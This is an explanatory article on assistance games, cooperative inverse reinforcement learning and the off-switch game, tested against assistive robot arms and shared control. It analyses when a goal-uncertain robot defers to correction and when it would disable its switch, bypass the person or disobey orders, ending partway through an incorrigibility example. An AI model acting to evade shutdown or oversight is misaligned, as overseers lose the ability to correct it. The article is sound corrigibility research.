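# Assistance games in robotics: whether uncertainty about human goals still makes robots accept correction

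## What assistance games and shared control are

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a robot that works for a person without knowing what the person wants. The person and the robot share one score, but only the person knows the scoring rule. Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published the best-known version in 2016. Shared control, also called shared autonomy, is an older engineering idea in which a person's commands and a robot's own assistance together steer one machine. Both ideas apply to robots that have to work out what a person is trying to do while helping them do it.

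A person with limited use of their hands might steer a robot arm by joystick, with a mug on the left of the table and a bottle on the right. Moving an arm with many joints this way is slow, so the robot helps with the reach and the grasp. It has to guess which object the person wants from their joystick movements alone.

The *objective*, usually written θ, is what the person wants. Here θ is either the mug or the bottle. In other tasks it is a set of weights, such as how much the person cares about speed compared with keeping a cup level. The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over possible objectives, for example 50 percent on each object before anyone touches the stick. *Goal inference* means updating that belief based on what the person does.

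To infer a person's objective from their behaviour, the robot needs a model of how objectives lead to actions. The model usually assumes a *noisily rational* human, who takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(K \cdot \text{value})$, where a larger $K$ means fewer mistakes. Suppose a push to the left is worth one unit more than a push to the right to someone who wants the mug, and the reverse for someone who wants the bottle. With $K = 1$, a person who wants the mug pushes left about 73 percent of the time. One push to the left therefore raises the robot's belief in the mug from 50 to 73 percent, and a second raises it to 88. With $K = 3$, a single push raises it to 95 percent. A robot that is 73 percent sure of the mug but acts as if it were certain is using a *point estimate*.

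A robot that keeps the whole belief can use it to plan. The standard tool is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a model of acting step by step while part of the situation stays hidden. Here the robot can observe the arm and the objects but not θ. A POMDP planner can compare going for the mug now with moving between the two objects until another push makes the goal clear.

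*Inverse reinforcement learning* extends the same kind of inference from a short list of goals to whole reward functions. It takes a record of a person's behaviour and finds the reward function that the behaviour maximizes. It usually assumes that the person does the task well and acts as if no one were watching.

### The cooperative game of 2016

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out to replace that assumption in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They saw two flaws in having a robot simply infer a person's reward function and adopt it as its own. The first is that a robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning could end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximizing the person's reward, which it can do better as it learns what that reward is. The second, deeper flaw is that standard inverse reinforcement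 learning doesn't account for how people and robots can cooperate in the learning. A person who knows that a robot is learning from them has good reason to behave differently, by explaining and demonstrating, and the robot has reason to ask questions.

Their replacement, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or CIRL, is a game between a human H and a robot R:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

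Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of the next state. $\Theta$ is the set of possible objectives, $R$ is the reward function, $P_0$ is the probability distribution over the first state and θ, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The robot receives this reward without knowing θ, but the human's actions give it evidence about θ.

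Hadfield-Menell later told the podcaster Daniel Filan that CIRL is a subclass of assistance games, meant as the simplest base case. The basic definition has changed little since. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and a robot take turns pursuing the human's objective, while the robot keeps a Bayesian belief about what that objective is.

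The first result about the game was that it is easier to solve than the general problem of two decision-makers who each hold private information. In the general problem, each has to reason about everything the other may have seen, and finding a solution is intractable even by the standards of planning theory. In CIRL the only private fact is θ, which the human learns at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces the problem to an ordinary POMDP for a single imaginary coordinator, who gives both players their rules before θ is drawn at random. The number of states in that POMDP is the number of world states times the number of objectives.

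The robot's belief about θ is therefore a *sufficient statistic*. To act optimally, the robot needs only the current state and this belief, not the rest of the history. If the arm is 88 percent confident that the mug is the goal, it doesn't matter whether that confidence came from two firm pushes or a minute of wavering.

The authors acknowledge that the coordinator's solution assumes the human and robot both follow a plan agreed in advance, but nobody can program the human to do so. This matters because what an action reveals about a person's goal depends on how that person generally acts. A hard push to the left is weak evidence if the person always pushes hard, but strong evidence if they are exaggerating to be understood.

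"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models apprenticeship, in which a human teaches a robot, as a game in two phases. The human and robot take turns while the robot learns, and then the robot works alone. In the paper's example, they make paperclips and staples, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the human prefers paperclips. Once the robot is alone, its best policy is to act as if θ equalled the average of its belief. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she acts as if alone, she makes two staples. A robot that assumes she is acting this way concludes only that θ is below 0.5, and acts on the average, 0.25. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up a little immediate reward, but the robot concludes that θ is 0.5, which is nearly right. In the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to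 0.55, whereas an expert acting alone does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

A person who acts as if alone is therefore generally a poor teacher, even when the robot expects them to act that way. A grid-world simulation supported this. A simulated human moved through a landscape of rewards, and the robot then had to navigate the same landscape from a random position. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, routes chosen to be instructive left the robot with less regret (reward lost through not knowing θ) than routes chosen to collect the most reward. The reward-collecting routes went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. No real people took part, and the simulated teacher knew precisely how the robot would learn.

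None of these results in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concern a person stopping or overriding the robot. The paper went online on 9 June 2016, and its latest revision, from February 2024, still has three theorems and a corollary, which deal with computing good policies, acting on an average, and teaching. Safety is a motive for the work. The introduction begins with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", and the authors hope that faster learning will prevent disastrous mistakes. But the remedy they develop is better communication. In the apprenticeship game, the robot ends up unsupervised, so nobody is there to correct it, and its remaining uncertainty then affects its actions only through the average. A reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper fairly summarized it as a model for "learning from demonstration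 problems".

The argument about accepting correction, the *deference rationale*, came some months later in a separate paper. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used CIRL as a template and showed that a robot unsure of the person's objective can have a positive incentive to leave its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the idea had its own sources in earlier work by Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, meaning openness to correction, and in Stuart Russell's arguments with other AI researchers over whether switching a machine off would be easy. The two papers share four authors and a formalism, but a roboticist could use everything in the June paper without encountering the deference rationale.

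### Hidden goals and blended commands

Roboticists were also inferring people's goals well before CIRL. The survey *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term "shared control" to the early 1970s and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where engineers designed systems that observed an operator's input, inferred the intended task and adjusted the commands to suit it. Two later works supplied the mathematics that assistive robots still use to do this.

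*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a hidden-goal model that Fern and colleagues first presented in 2007. A user picks a goal from a finite list, and the assistant sees the user's actions but not the goal. The two take turns. After the user takes action $a$ in state $s$, the assistant multiplies the probability of each goal $g$ by $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the chance that a user with that goal would take that action, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The initial estimate of $\pi$ is the noisily rational formula. The assistant then chooses the option with the best expected value across goals, including doing nothing. Doing nothing is often best when the belief is spread over many goals, because a wrong move can set the user back.

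Uncertainty already made assistants cautious about when to help, but it did not determine whether the user could stop the help. For their cleanest results, Fern and colleagues assumed that the user could ignore the assistant, rather than deriving this from its uncertainty. In this restricted model, each assistant action is an offer, a competent user accepts any offer that serves the goal, and a bad offer carries no penalty. If the assistant always makes the offer most likely to suit the remaining goals, each refusal is evidence that rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, the user therefore never has to refuse more than three offers.

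They tested the idea on people in a small computer game. The player crosses a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold while the assistant opens doors, and the player can use a different door from the one the assistant opened. With one version of the assistant, players opened 339 doors on errands that would have required them to open at least 750 without help. That assistant reduced the number of doors players had to open by 55 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for one that opened doors at random and 78 percent for one that was told the goal.

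CIRL contains this model as a special case in which θ is a goal state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment, with habits for the assistant to learn, whereas the human in CIRL is a player who can choose to teach the robot.

The other piece of work deals with a problem that turn-taking hides. On the joystick arm, person and robot move the same joints at the same moment, so something has to decide whose command counts for how much. That rule is called *arbitration*. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that a wide range of existing methods fit one formula:

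$$\text{robot action} = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

$U$ is where the user's input would take the arm next, $P$ is where the robot predicts it should go, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the prediction. Suppose the person pushes toward the bottle at 10 centimetres a second, while the robot predicts that they want the mug and would move the opposite way at the same speed. At α = 0.3, the arm moves toward the bottle at 4 centimetres a second. At α = 0.5, it doesn't move. At α = 0.8, it moves toward the mug at 6 centimetres a second while the person pushes against it.

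Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the person can always find some input that breaks such a standstill, unless the robot is designed to cancel every input or stops and ignores them all. This guarantee covers only standstills, so an arm at α = 1 can still travel steadily to the wrong object.

To produce the prediction $P$, the robot finds the single most probable goal given the user's movements so far, using the same exponential assumption about human error, and plans a path to that goal. Its remaining uncertainty about the goal affects its behavior only through α, which Dragan and Srinivasa argued should rise with the robot's confidence. The stated aim was for the robot to carry out "what the user actually wants rather than what the user commands".

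To test how steeply α should rise, researchers had eight students steer an arm toward the farther of two objects with their own body movements, tracked by camera. A timid mode never took over completely, while an aggressive one took charge once the robot's confidence passed a threshold. In half of the tasks, the researchers had the robot start with the wrong object as its target, and those tasks took about 30 seconds longer on average. Timid help was clearly better when the robot was wrong, and aggressive help was faster on hard tasks when it was right. The researchers estimated from these timings that aggressive help is better overall only if the robot is wrong less than 16 percent of the time, though a study of eight people can support only a rough figure. When the arm headed for the wrong object, users quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence, and it began to follow them.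 The researchers concluded that arbitration should also take into account the robot's confidence in the user, meaning how easy the task is for that person. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, added that it should depend on the individual user.

This robot accepted correction four years before the off-switch paper. It gives way because its designers tied α to confidence. It never calculates that giving way serves the person better than carrying on. Blending of this kind remains common. Of the 195 shared-control papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues sorted, 32 blend inputs and 22 infer intent or goals. Assistive robots are the largest area of application. Other shared-control robots plan over the whole belief instead of using a single best guess.

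### What became of the deference rationale

Roboticists have built uncertainty about θ into robots that people steer, push and work beside, which are an obvious place to apply the deference rationale. The question is whether they applied it. One possible answer is that they did. On this view, because the robots are unsure of the objective, they treat a person's resistance as evidence about what the person wants and calculate that yielding is the better choice. The other possible answer is that roboticists adopted goal inference without the rationale. The robot then tries to resolve its uncertainty quickly so that it can start helping, and if it yields at all, it does so because of a hand-set α, a soft joint or a stop button. People who accept the second answer can still disagree about whether it matters, since goal inference came before the rationale and perhaps nothing was lost.

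While the robot is unsure, the two kinds of machine can be hard to tell apart, because both accept correction. A better test is a case where the robot has become confident but is wrong. For example, the person at the joystick may want a spoon instead of the mug or the bottle, when the spoon was never on the robot's list of possible goals.

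## Why uncertainty can make a robot accept correction

The deference rationale rests on a single decision. A robot has an action in mind, a person has an off switch, and the robot can settle whether the person gets to use it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot the first move and three options:

- Act at once ($a$). This covers every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch.
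- Propose the action and wait ($w(a)$). The person then either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.
- Switch itself off ($s$).

$U$ is the action's value to the person, where a switched-off robot is worth 0. When an arm is about to grip the mug, $U$ is positive if the person wants the mug and negative if they want the bottle. The person knows $U$. The robot aims to maximize $U$ but has only a belief about what it is.

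In the model, the off switch works only if the robot allows it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the authors wanted to understand a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the model had to include a way of bypassing it. The same point applies to real machines, since an arm that cannot resist a stop button stops because of its wiring, whatever it believes about the person.

In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) puts this decision inside a slightly longer game, in which the person first does something that gives the robot information about θ. This is closer to the joystick arm, where a few pushes shape the robot's belief before it has to decide whether to grasp.

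### Why a robot with a belief waits

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead when it is worth $U$. Acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]$. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

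If Δ is positive, the robot leaves the decision to the person. If it is negative, the robot acts or switches itself off, whichever looks better.

Start with a perfectly rational person, who allows the action when $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Split the robot's belief into a possible gain and a possible loss. Let $G$ be the probability that the action is good times its average value when good, and let $L$ be the probability that it is harmful times the average harm. Acting takes both and is worth $G - L$. Waiting is worth $G$, because the person blocks every harmful case. Subtracting gives

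$$\Delta = G - \max\{G - L,\, 0\} = \min\{G, L\}$$

Neither $G$ nor $L$ can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot assigns any nonzero probability to both a good and a harmful result, $G$ and $L$ are both positive and waiting is strictly best. This is the paper's first theorem, and it holds even for a robot that is highly confident its action is good.

Suppose the arm is about to grasp the mug. The grasp is worth +2 if the person wants the mug, and −3 if the person wants the bottle and has to wait while the arm puts the mug back. The arm assigns these cases probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so $G = 1.4$ and $L = 0.9$. Acting is worth $1.4 - 0.9 = 0.5$ and waiting is worth 1.4, so the gain from waiting is $\Delta = 0.9$, which equals the harm that the robot expects the person to prevent.

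Suppose the same robot instead uses a point estimate, the most likely value of +2. It calculates that acting and waiting are both worth 2, since a rational person will surely say yes. Δ is 0, so the robot has no reason to keep the switch working. If the person makes the wrong choice even one time in twenty, the value of waiting falls to 1.9 and the robot acts. With the full belief, the robot would value waiting for the same person at about 1.29 and acting at 0.5.

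Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that a robot certain of $U$ does best to wait only if the person is perfectly rational. They find this unsurprising, because a robot that really knows what the person wants should prevent the person's mistakes.

Keeping the average instead of the likeliest value does not help, because a robot that is certain the grasp is worth 0.5 also loses by waiting for someone who errs. A robot with an off switch can learn more about the reward from the person's response, so replacing its belief about rewards with the average can change what it does. The replacement makes no difference in an ordinary planning problem where the robot can't learn anything more about the reward. The apprentice robot in the CIRL paper faced such a problem, because it worked alone once training was over.

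The theorem is closely related to I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a decision worse on average for someone who maximizes expected utility. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) identifies three assumptions that the off-switch argument inherits from that proof. The robot must maximize expected utility, be certain that it will update its belief by Bayes' rule, and be able to learn for free. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case, or that uses ranges of probability instead of exact figures, can rationally turn down free information. Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so an advanced agent should give some probability to getting it wrong.

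These objections matter less for a joystick arm choosing among a handful of objects, where an exact update takes a few multiplications. Learning by asking is more of a problem, since every question interrupts a person who wanted help. Neth retells an example of Stuart Russell's in which a digital assistant, Rob, is considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. If Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with all values equally likely, booking outright is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. Rob still has a reason to ask, but an inconvenience to Alice of more than half a unit would outweigh it.

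### When the person makes mistakes

No real person is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which it would be irresponsible to equip with a big red off switch for the child. To cover cases between the toddler and the perfect judge, they again use a noisily rational person:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-U/\beta)}$$

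A larger β means more mistakes, so β is the inverse of the $K$ used earlier for the joystick. At β = 0 the person is perfectly rational, and as β grows their choice approaches a coin toss.

They also assume that the robot's belief about $U$ is Gaussian, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their second theorem is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

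where $C$ is the event that the person overrides what the robot would have done by itself. If μ is positive the robot would have acted, so $C$ means that the person stops it. If μ is negative the robot would have switched itself off, so $C$ means that the person tells it to go ahead.

The proof uses the fact that, for any Gaussian $U$ and smooth function π, $\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[d\pi/dU]$. The left-hand side is the value of waiting. When μ is positive, acting is worth μ, so the value of waiting minus the value of acting is $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[d\pi/dU] - \mu(1 - \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)])$, where $1 - \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]$ is the probability that the person stops the robot. The same method works when μ is negative.

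The term $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ is what the robot would expect to lose if its switch went off at random. The term with σ² is the benefit of having a person control the switch, since a person's choices can depend on the action's value. The slope $d\pi/dU$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action when it is worth slightly more. If their choices don't depend on its value, the slope is zero and only the expected loss remains. The factor σ² makes the same response more valuable to a robot that is less certain of the action's value.

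The robot accepts correction mainly because the person's choice depends on the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot instead treats the person as part of the environment, stopping it with some fixed probability, waiting can never beat the better of acting and switching off, so the robot is at best indifferent. Similarly, Soares and colleagues found in 2015 that for robots with a fixed utility function, adjusting that function could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

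For a perfectly rational person the slope is a spike at $U = 0$, and the theorem becomes $\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - |\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma)$, where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The formulas give these values for an action that the robot expects to be worth μ = 1:

| σ | Robot's probability that the action is harmful | Δ, rational person | Δ, person with β = 1 |
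|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.23 |

Reducing σ from 2 to 0.5 makes the robot's incentive to ask about ninety times smaller, even with a rational person. With the error-prone person, the incentive becomes negative, so the robot with the narrower belief acts without asking.

Goal inference narrows the robot's belief. Each push on the joystick that fits the mug reduces σ, and with it the robot's reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that if the inference is correct and has truly removed the uncertainty, the robot arguably doesn't need an off switch. But μ and σ describe only the robot's belief, and the formula doesn't account for whether that belief is true. If the person wanted a spoon that was never on the robot's list of possible goals, a robot that has become sure of the mug still calculates a Δ close to zero.

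The Gaussian belief is a convenience. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any belief and any pattern of human error. Five numbers are enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $g$ its average value when good and $\ell$ the average harm when bad. Let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the probabilities that the person chooses correctly in the good and bad cases. Then

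$$\text{value of waiting} = p\,r_+\,g - (1-p)(1-r_-)\,\ell$$

In the mug example, if the person errs at the same rate ε whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth $1.4 - 2.3\varepsilon$. This is more than the 0.5 from acting as long as the person is wrong less than about 39 percent of the time. A robot that keeps its uncertainty can therefore benefit from waiting even for quite an unreliable person, while a robot that uses only the point estimate will not wait for anyone who ever stops a good action.

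The two kinds of mistake may not be equally common. Suppose the person misses half of the harmful grasps. The robot should still wait if the person wrongly stops a quarter of the good ones, but not if they stop a third.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the argument about the toddler "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability", since the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. That seems right ethically, but in the mathematics a slip of the hand has the same effect as poor judgement, because both weaken the link between the value of an action and whether the person stops it. By this formula, an assistive robot that accurately models a user's tremor as noise on the joystick will have less reason to wait for that user, unless they have some clearer way to respond.

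In both of these papers the robot's belief is given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns it from the person's choices. In the running example, a person compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the robot fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, to the person's taste. The range of plausible curves is still wide after eight comparisons and much narrower after thirty. The robot must then make a new recipe, keep the old one, or propose the new one and let the person decide. The person sometimes confuses dishes that they like almost equally.

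Benavoli and colleagues also conclude that the robot must be uncertain about the person's utility if it is to leave its off switch alone. They object that it is counterintuitive to model a person who errs as minimizing their own utility, as Wängberg and colleagues do. With only two choices, this doesn't change the arithmetic, because the wrong choice is always the one with lower utility.

### The price of uncertainty and other sources of information

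If uncertainty makes robots defer, a designer might want to add more of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this by simulating a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers. Each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of what they want. The designer can make the robot defer more by programming it to treat that indication as less reliable than it is.

Adding uncertainty increased the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot was most valuable to its customers when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Beyond that point its value fell, and more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Asking permission protects the person from a bad proposal, but it doesn't help the robot find a good one. A robot arm that ignores most of the joystick input will usually propose the wrong object from a table of twenty, and the person will refuse it. The authors conclude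 that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

The model also assumes that the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's response, a limitation that matters more for robots with good sensors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide whether to act. Suppose the person in the mug example errs 10 percent of the time, so that waiting is worth 1.17. If checking a record of past meals would reveal for certain which object they want but reduce the value by 0.1, then bypassing the person and checking would be worth 1.3. The person's response could only introduce mistakes after the robot had checked the record.

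In *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI agents treat human overrides, the conditions for deference include calibrated uncertainty, a person whose interventions are informative, and the absence of other sources that make those interventions redundant. Gaze-tracking cameras and logs of earlier sessions help a robot infer the person's goals, but they can also make the person's correction redundant in the robot's calculation.

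### Five questions for a robot paper

The off-switch game has one action and one response, but no robot arm works that way. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and a robot can have some form of the incentive to accept correction without solving one exactly. The parts of the theorem translate into five questions about any robot that infers what a person wants.

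1. Does the robot keep a belief about the objective, or a point estimate? The answer depends on what enters its planning. Many systems could compute a probability for every goal and then plan for the likeliest, or for the average, and by that stage σ is zero.

2. Does it read a correction as evidence about the objective? This is the slope term. A robot that treats a shove as a disturbance for its motors to cancel learns nothing from it about what the person wants. One that goes limp whenever someone pushes it may be safe to touch, but it learns nothing either.

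3. Could it avoid or outweigh a correction? If it couldn't, its compliance is no evidence of an incentive. In shared control, bypassing the person rarely means disabling a switch. It can mean an arbitration weight close to 1, or a grasp so quick that it is over before the person reacts.

4. Does its planning give value to leaving the person able to correct it? Learning from a shove after it happens is different from taking the possibility of one into account beforehand. To calculate anything like Δ, a planner has to look ahead to what the person might do and what it would learn from that. A robot without this step could update its belief perfectly after every correction and still see no loss in making the next one harder.

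5. Does this survive a wrong model? The robot calculates Δ from its own belief and its own model of the person. Their real objective may be missing from its list, their mistakes may follow a different pattern, or they may know less about the situation than the robot does, a case that Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, analyse.

Filan called the off-switch robot's behaviour "calculated deference" and worried that it might be brittle if the robot were wrong about what the person wants. Filan hoped for a robot that complies even when it thinks the instruction is a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell replied that the choice depends on how well the designers have identified the features that matter to the decision. Calculated deference gives better results if they have done this well, as might be true of a self-driving car, but otherwise the robot should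 simply defer, at least for a long initial period.

A robot can be open to correction in some ways but not others. Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arm, which blended the person's input with its own plan, treated resistance as evidence about the person's goal. But it planned for a single goal, and it could overpower the person when the arbitration weight, which sets the robot's share of control, was high. Its planning placed no value on the person's ability to push back, and it could not predict a goal that wasn't on its list.

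The robotics papers discussed below either formulate their problem as an assistance game or cite a paper that does. A few others, included for comparison, study a person and a robot sharing a task without using the framework. These papers do not cover all the work that cites CIRL or the off-switch paper. They can show that a certain kind of robot exists and how people fared with it. If none of them describes a robot that meets all five tests, that is weaker evidence that no such robot exists, since someone may have built one and described it in other terms.

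## When inferring a person's goals makes a robot less obedient

With most real robots, the person acts first, by pushing a joystick or giving an order, and the robot decides how to interpret it. This reverses the order of the off-switch game, in which the robot proposes an action and the person responds. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied the case where the person acts first and found that as a robot gets better at inferring what a fallible person wants, it obeys that person less often.

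### Orders as evidence

Milli and colleagues call their model the *supervision POMDP*. At each step, the person orders an action, and the robot then chooses which action to take. The objective θ lists the weights on features of the task, such as speed or the tilt of a cup. The reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is the weighted sum $\theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, where φ lists how much of each feature the action has. The person knows θ and gives noisily rational orders, with a larger β again meaning more mistakes. For most of the analysis, they also assume that each step brings a new state that doesn't depend on earlier actions, so the robot never has to give up reward now to learn.

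They define two quantities for round $n$, in which the person orders $o_n$ and the robot does $a_n$:

$$\text{obedience: } \mathcal{O}_n = \Pr(a_n = o_n) \qquad \text{autonomy advantage: } A_n = \mathbb{E}[R(s_n, a_n) - R(s_n, o_n)]$$

By definition, a robot that always follows orders has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so any robot with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey. Showing that a goal-inferring robot has a positive advantage is harder.

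Because reward is linear in θ, the action with the highest expected reward is the one that is best for the *posterior mean*, the average of the robot's belief after hearing the orders so far. The robot could always choose to follow orders, so its best policy cannot earn less reward on average than blind obedience. The two earn the same only if the robot never departs from its orders, and Milli and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the person is perfectly rational. In that case, the robot keeps only those values of θ under which every order so far, including the latest, is the best action. The latest order is then best whichever of those values is true, so the robot has no reason to overrule it. If the person is not perfectly rational, the robot earns more reward on average by correcting their mistakes.

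A robot whose estimate converges on the true θ eventually gains the largest possible advantage, and by then it follows only optimal orders. This advantage is larger when the person is less rational, but the robot takes longer to reach it because error-prone orders are weaker evidence about θ.

On average, the person benefits from this disobedience if the robot's model is right. But the supervision POMDP has no equivalent of leaving an off switch alone. The person gives an order at every step, without penalty and whatever the robot does, so the robot has no need to protect the person's ability to give orders. Researchers can therefore use this setup to test whether a robot treats a correction as evidence, and whether it still does so when its model is wrong, but not whether it would plan to keep the person able to correct it.

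### Why a cruder estimate obeys the first order

Finding the posterior mean can take a lot of computation in a complex task, so Milli and colleagues also study a robot that uses the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. This estimate ignores what the robot believed beforehand.

Suppose that bringing the right object is worth 1 to the person and bringing the wrong one is worth −1. Based on earlier users, the robot is 90 percent sure that the person wants the mug. With β = 2, a person orders the object they want 73 percent of the time. When the person orders the bottle, the robot's belief that they want the bottle rises from 10 to 23 percent. The mug still has the higher posterior mean value, so the robot brings the mug. A second order for the bottle raises the belief to 45 percent, and the robot refuses again, but it obeys the third order. The maximum-likelihood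 robot brings the bottle at the first request, because someone who wants the bottle is more likely to order it than someone who wants the mug.

This holds for any first order that is the best action under at least one θ. Multiplying that θ by a large number makes the order almost certain, so the best-fitting θ gives the order a probability above one half and so ranks it above every other action. The proof caps the size of θ because otherwise a larger θ would always fit better and there would be no best estimate. If any goal-inferring robot of this kind would follow the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot does too. The guarantee covers only the first order. After two orders for the mug, the same robot treats an order for the bottle as a mistake.

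A robot using the cruder estimate also chooses the same action even if it misjudges how often the person errs. The probability of an order depends only on the ratio θ/β, so a wrong β rescales the estimate without changing which action ranks highest. A wrong β can change the posterior-mean robot's choice. If it assumed β = 0.5 in the example, it would treat the first bottle order as strong evidence, put the probability of the bottle at 86 percent and obey at once.

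The result is hard to reconcile with the off-switch theorem, in which a robot with a point estimate had no positive reason to wait. Benavoli and colleagues confirmed the theorem's claim about such robots in 1,000 simulations of their signalling game. Each simulated robot received 30 noisy comparisons from a person and then chose to act, do nothing or defer. Robots that kept only the single most probable utility function never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations of the full belief sometimes did, and the three kinds made broadly similar decisions. Benavoli and colleagues also proved that if answering itself reduces the person's utility at all, a robot without uncertainty will always disable its switch, even when the person is perfectly rational.

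The two findings concern different behaviour. Milli and colleagues' robot complies with an order it has already heard. In the signalling game, the robot must decide whether to let the person speak again, and it gains nothing by doing so if it expects the answer to resolve no uncertainty. A shared-control arm could therefore follow the joystick faithfully and still have nothing to gain from pausing before it grasps.

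### Missing features, extra features and a test period

Milli and colleagues tested the effect of wrong models in simulation. In each episode they drew the weights θ from a standard normal distribution. Each round offered ten actions, each with ten randomly drawn features, and the simulated person gave orders with β = 2. With the right features, the maximum-likelihood robot earned more than a blindly obedient one and approached the maximum advantage, while its obedience fell.

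In a further experiment, the robot's model had either too many features or too few. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and it still eventually reached the maximum advantage over a robot that simply follows orders. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could leave the person worse off than if it had simply followed orders.

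A likely reason for the difference is that extra features give the robot more ways to explain an unusual order. If a person orders a slow, roundabout reach to keep the arm away from a sleeping cat, a robot with no feature for the cat has to treat the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also proposes a way to detect a model with too few features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it fits θ to that order alone and checks whether that θ would have led it to choose the ordered action. Given the result about first orders, a robot with the right features should nearly always pass. If the pass rate is noticeably below 100 percent, the robot keeps obeying permanently; otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulation, this robot did better than the plain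 maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The check tests each order separately, so it can detect a gap only if the gap makes a single order inexplicable. If the spoon lies just behind the mug, a push towards it looks like a push towards the mug. The check also depends on a property of the maximum-likelihood estimate, and Milli and colleagues found no equally simple test for the posterior-mean robot.

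They compare the method directly with assistive teleoperation, including Dragan and Srinivasa's blended commands and a 2015 planner by Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell that treats the user's goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. Such systems assume that the robot should assist. The test period first checks whether it should, and a robot that fails hands control back to the person. On the joystick arm, handing back control would mean setting the arbitration weight α to zero and passing the person's commands through unchanged.

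### A robot with an error in its objective

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how badly a value-learning robot can behave when its designers make a mistake. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. In one case in ten, a sign error gives the robot the formula $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

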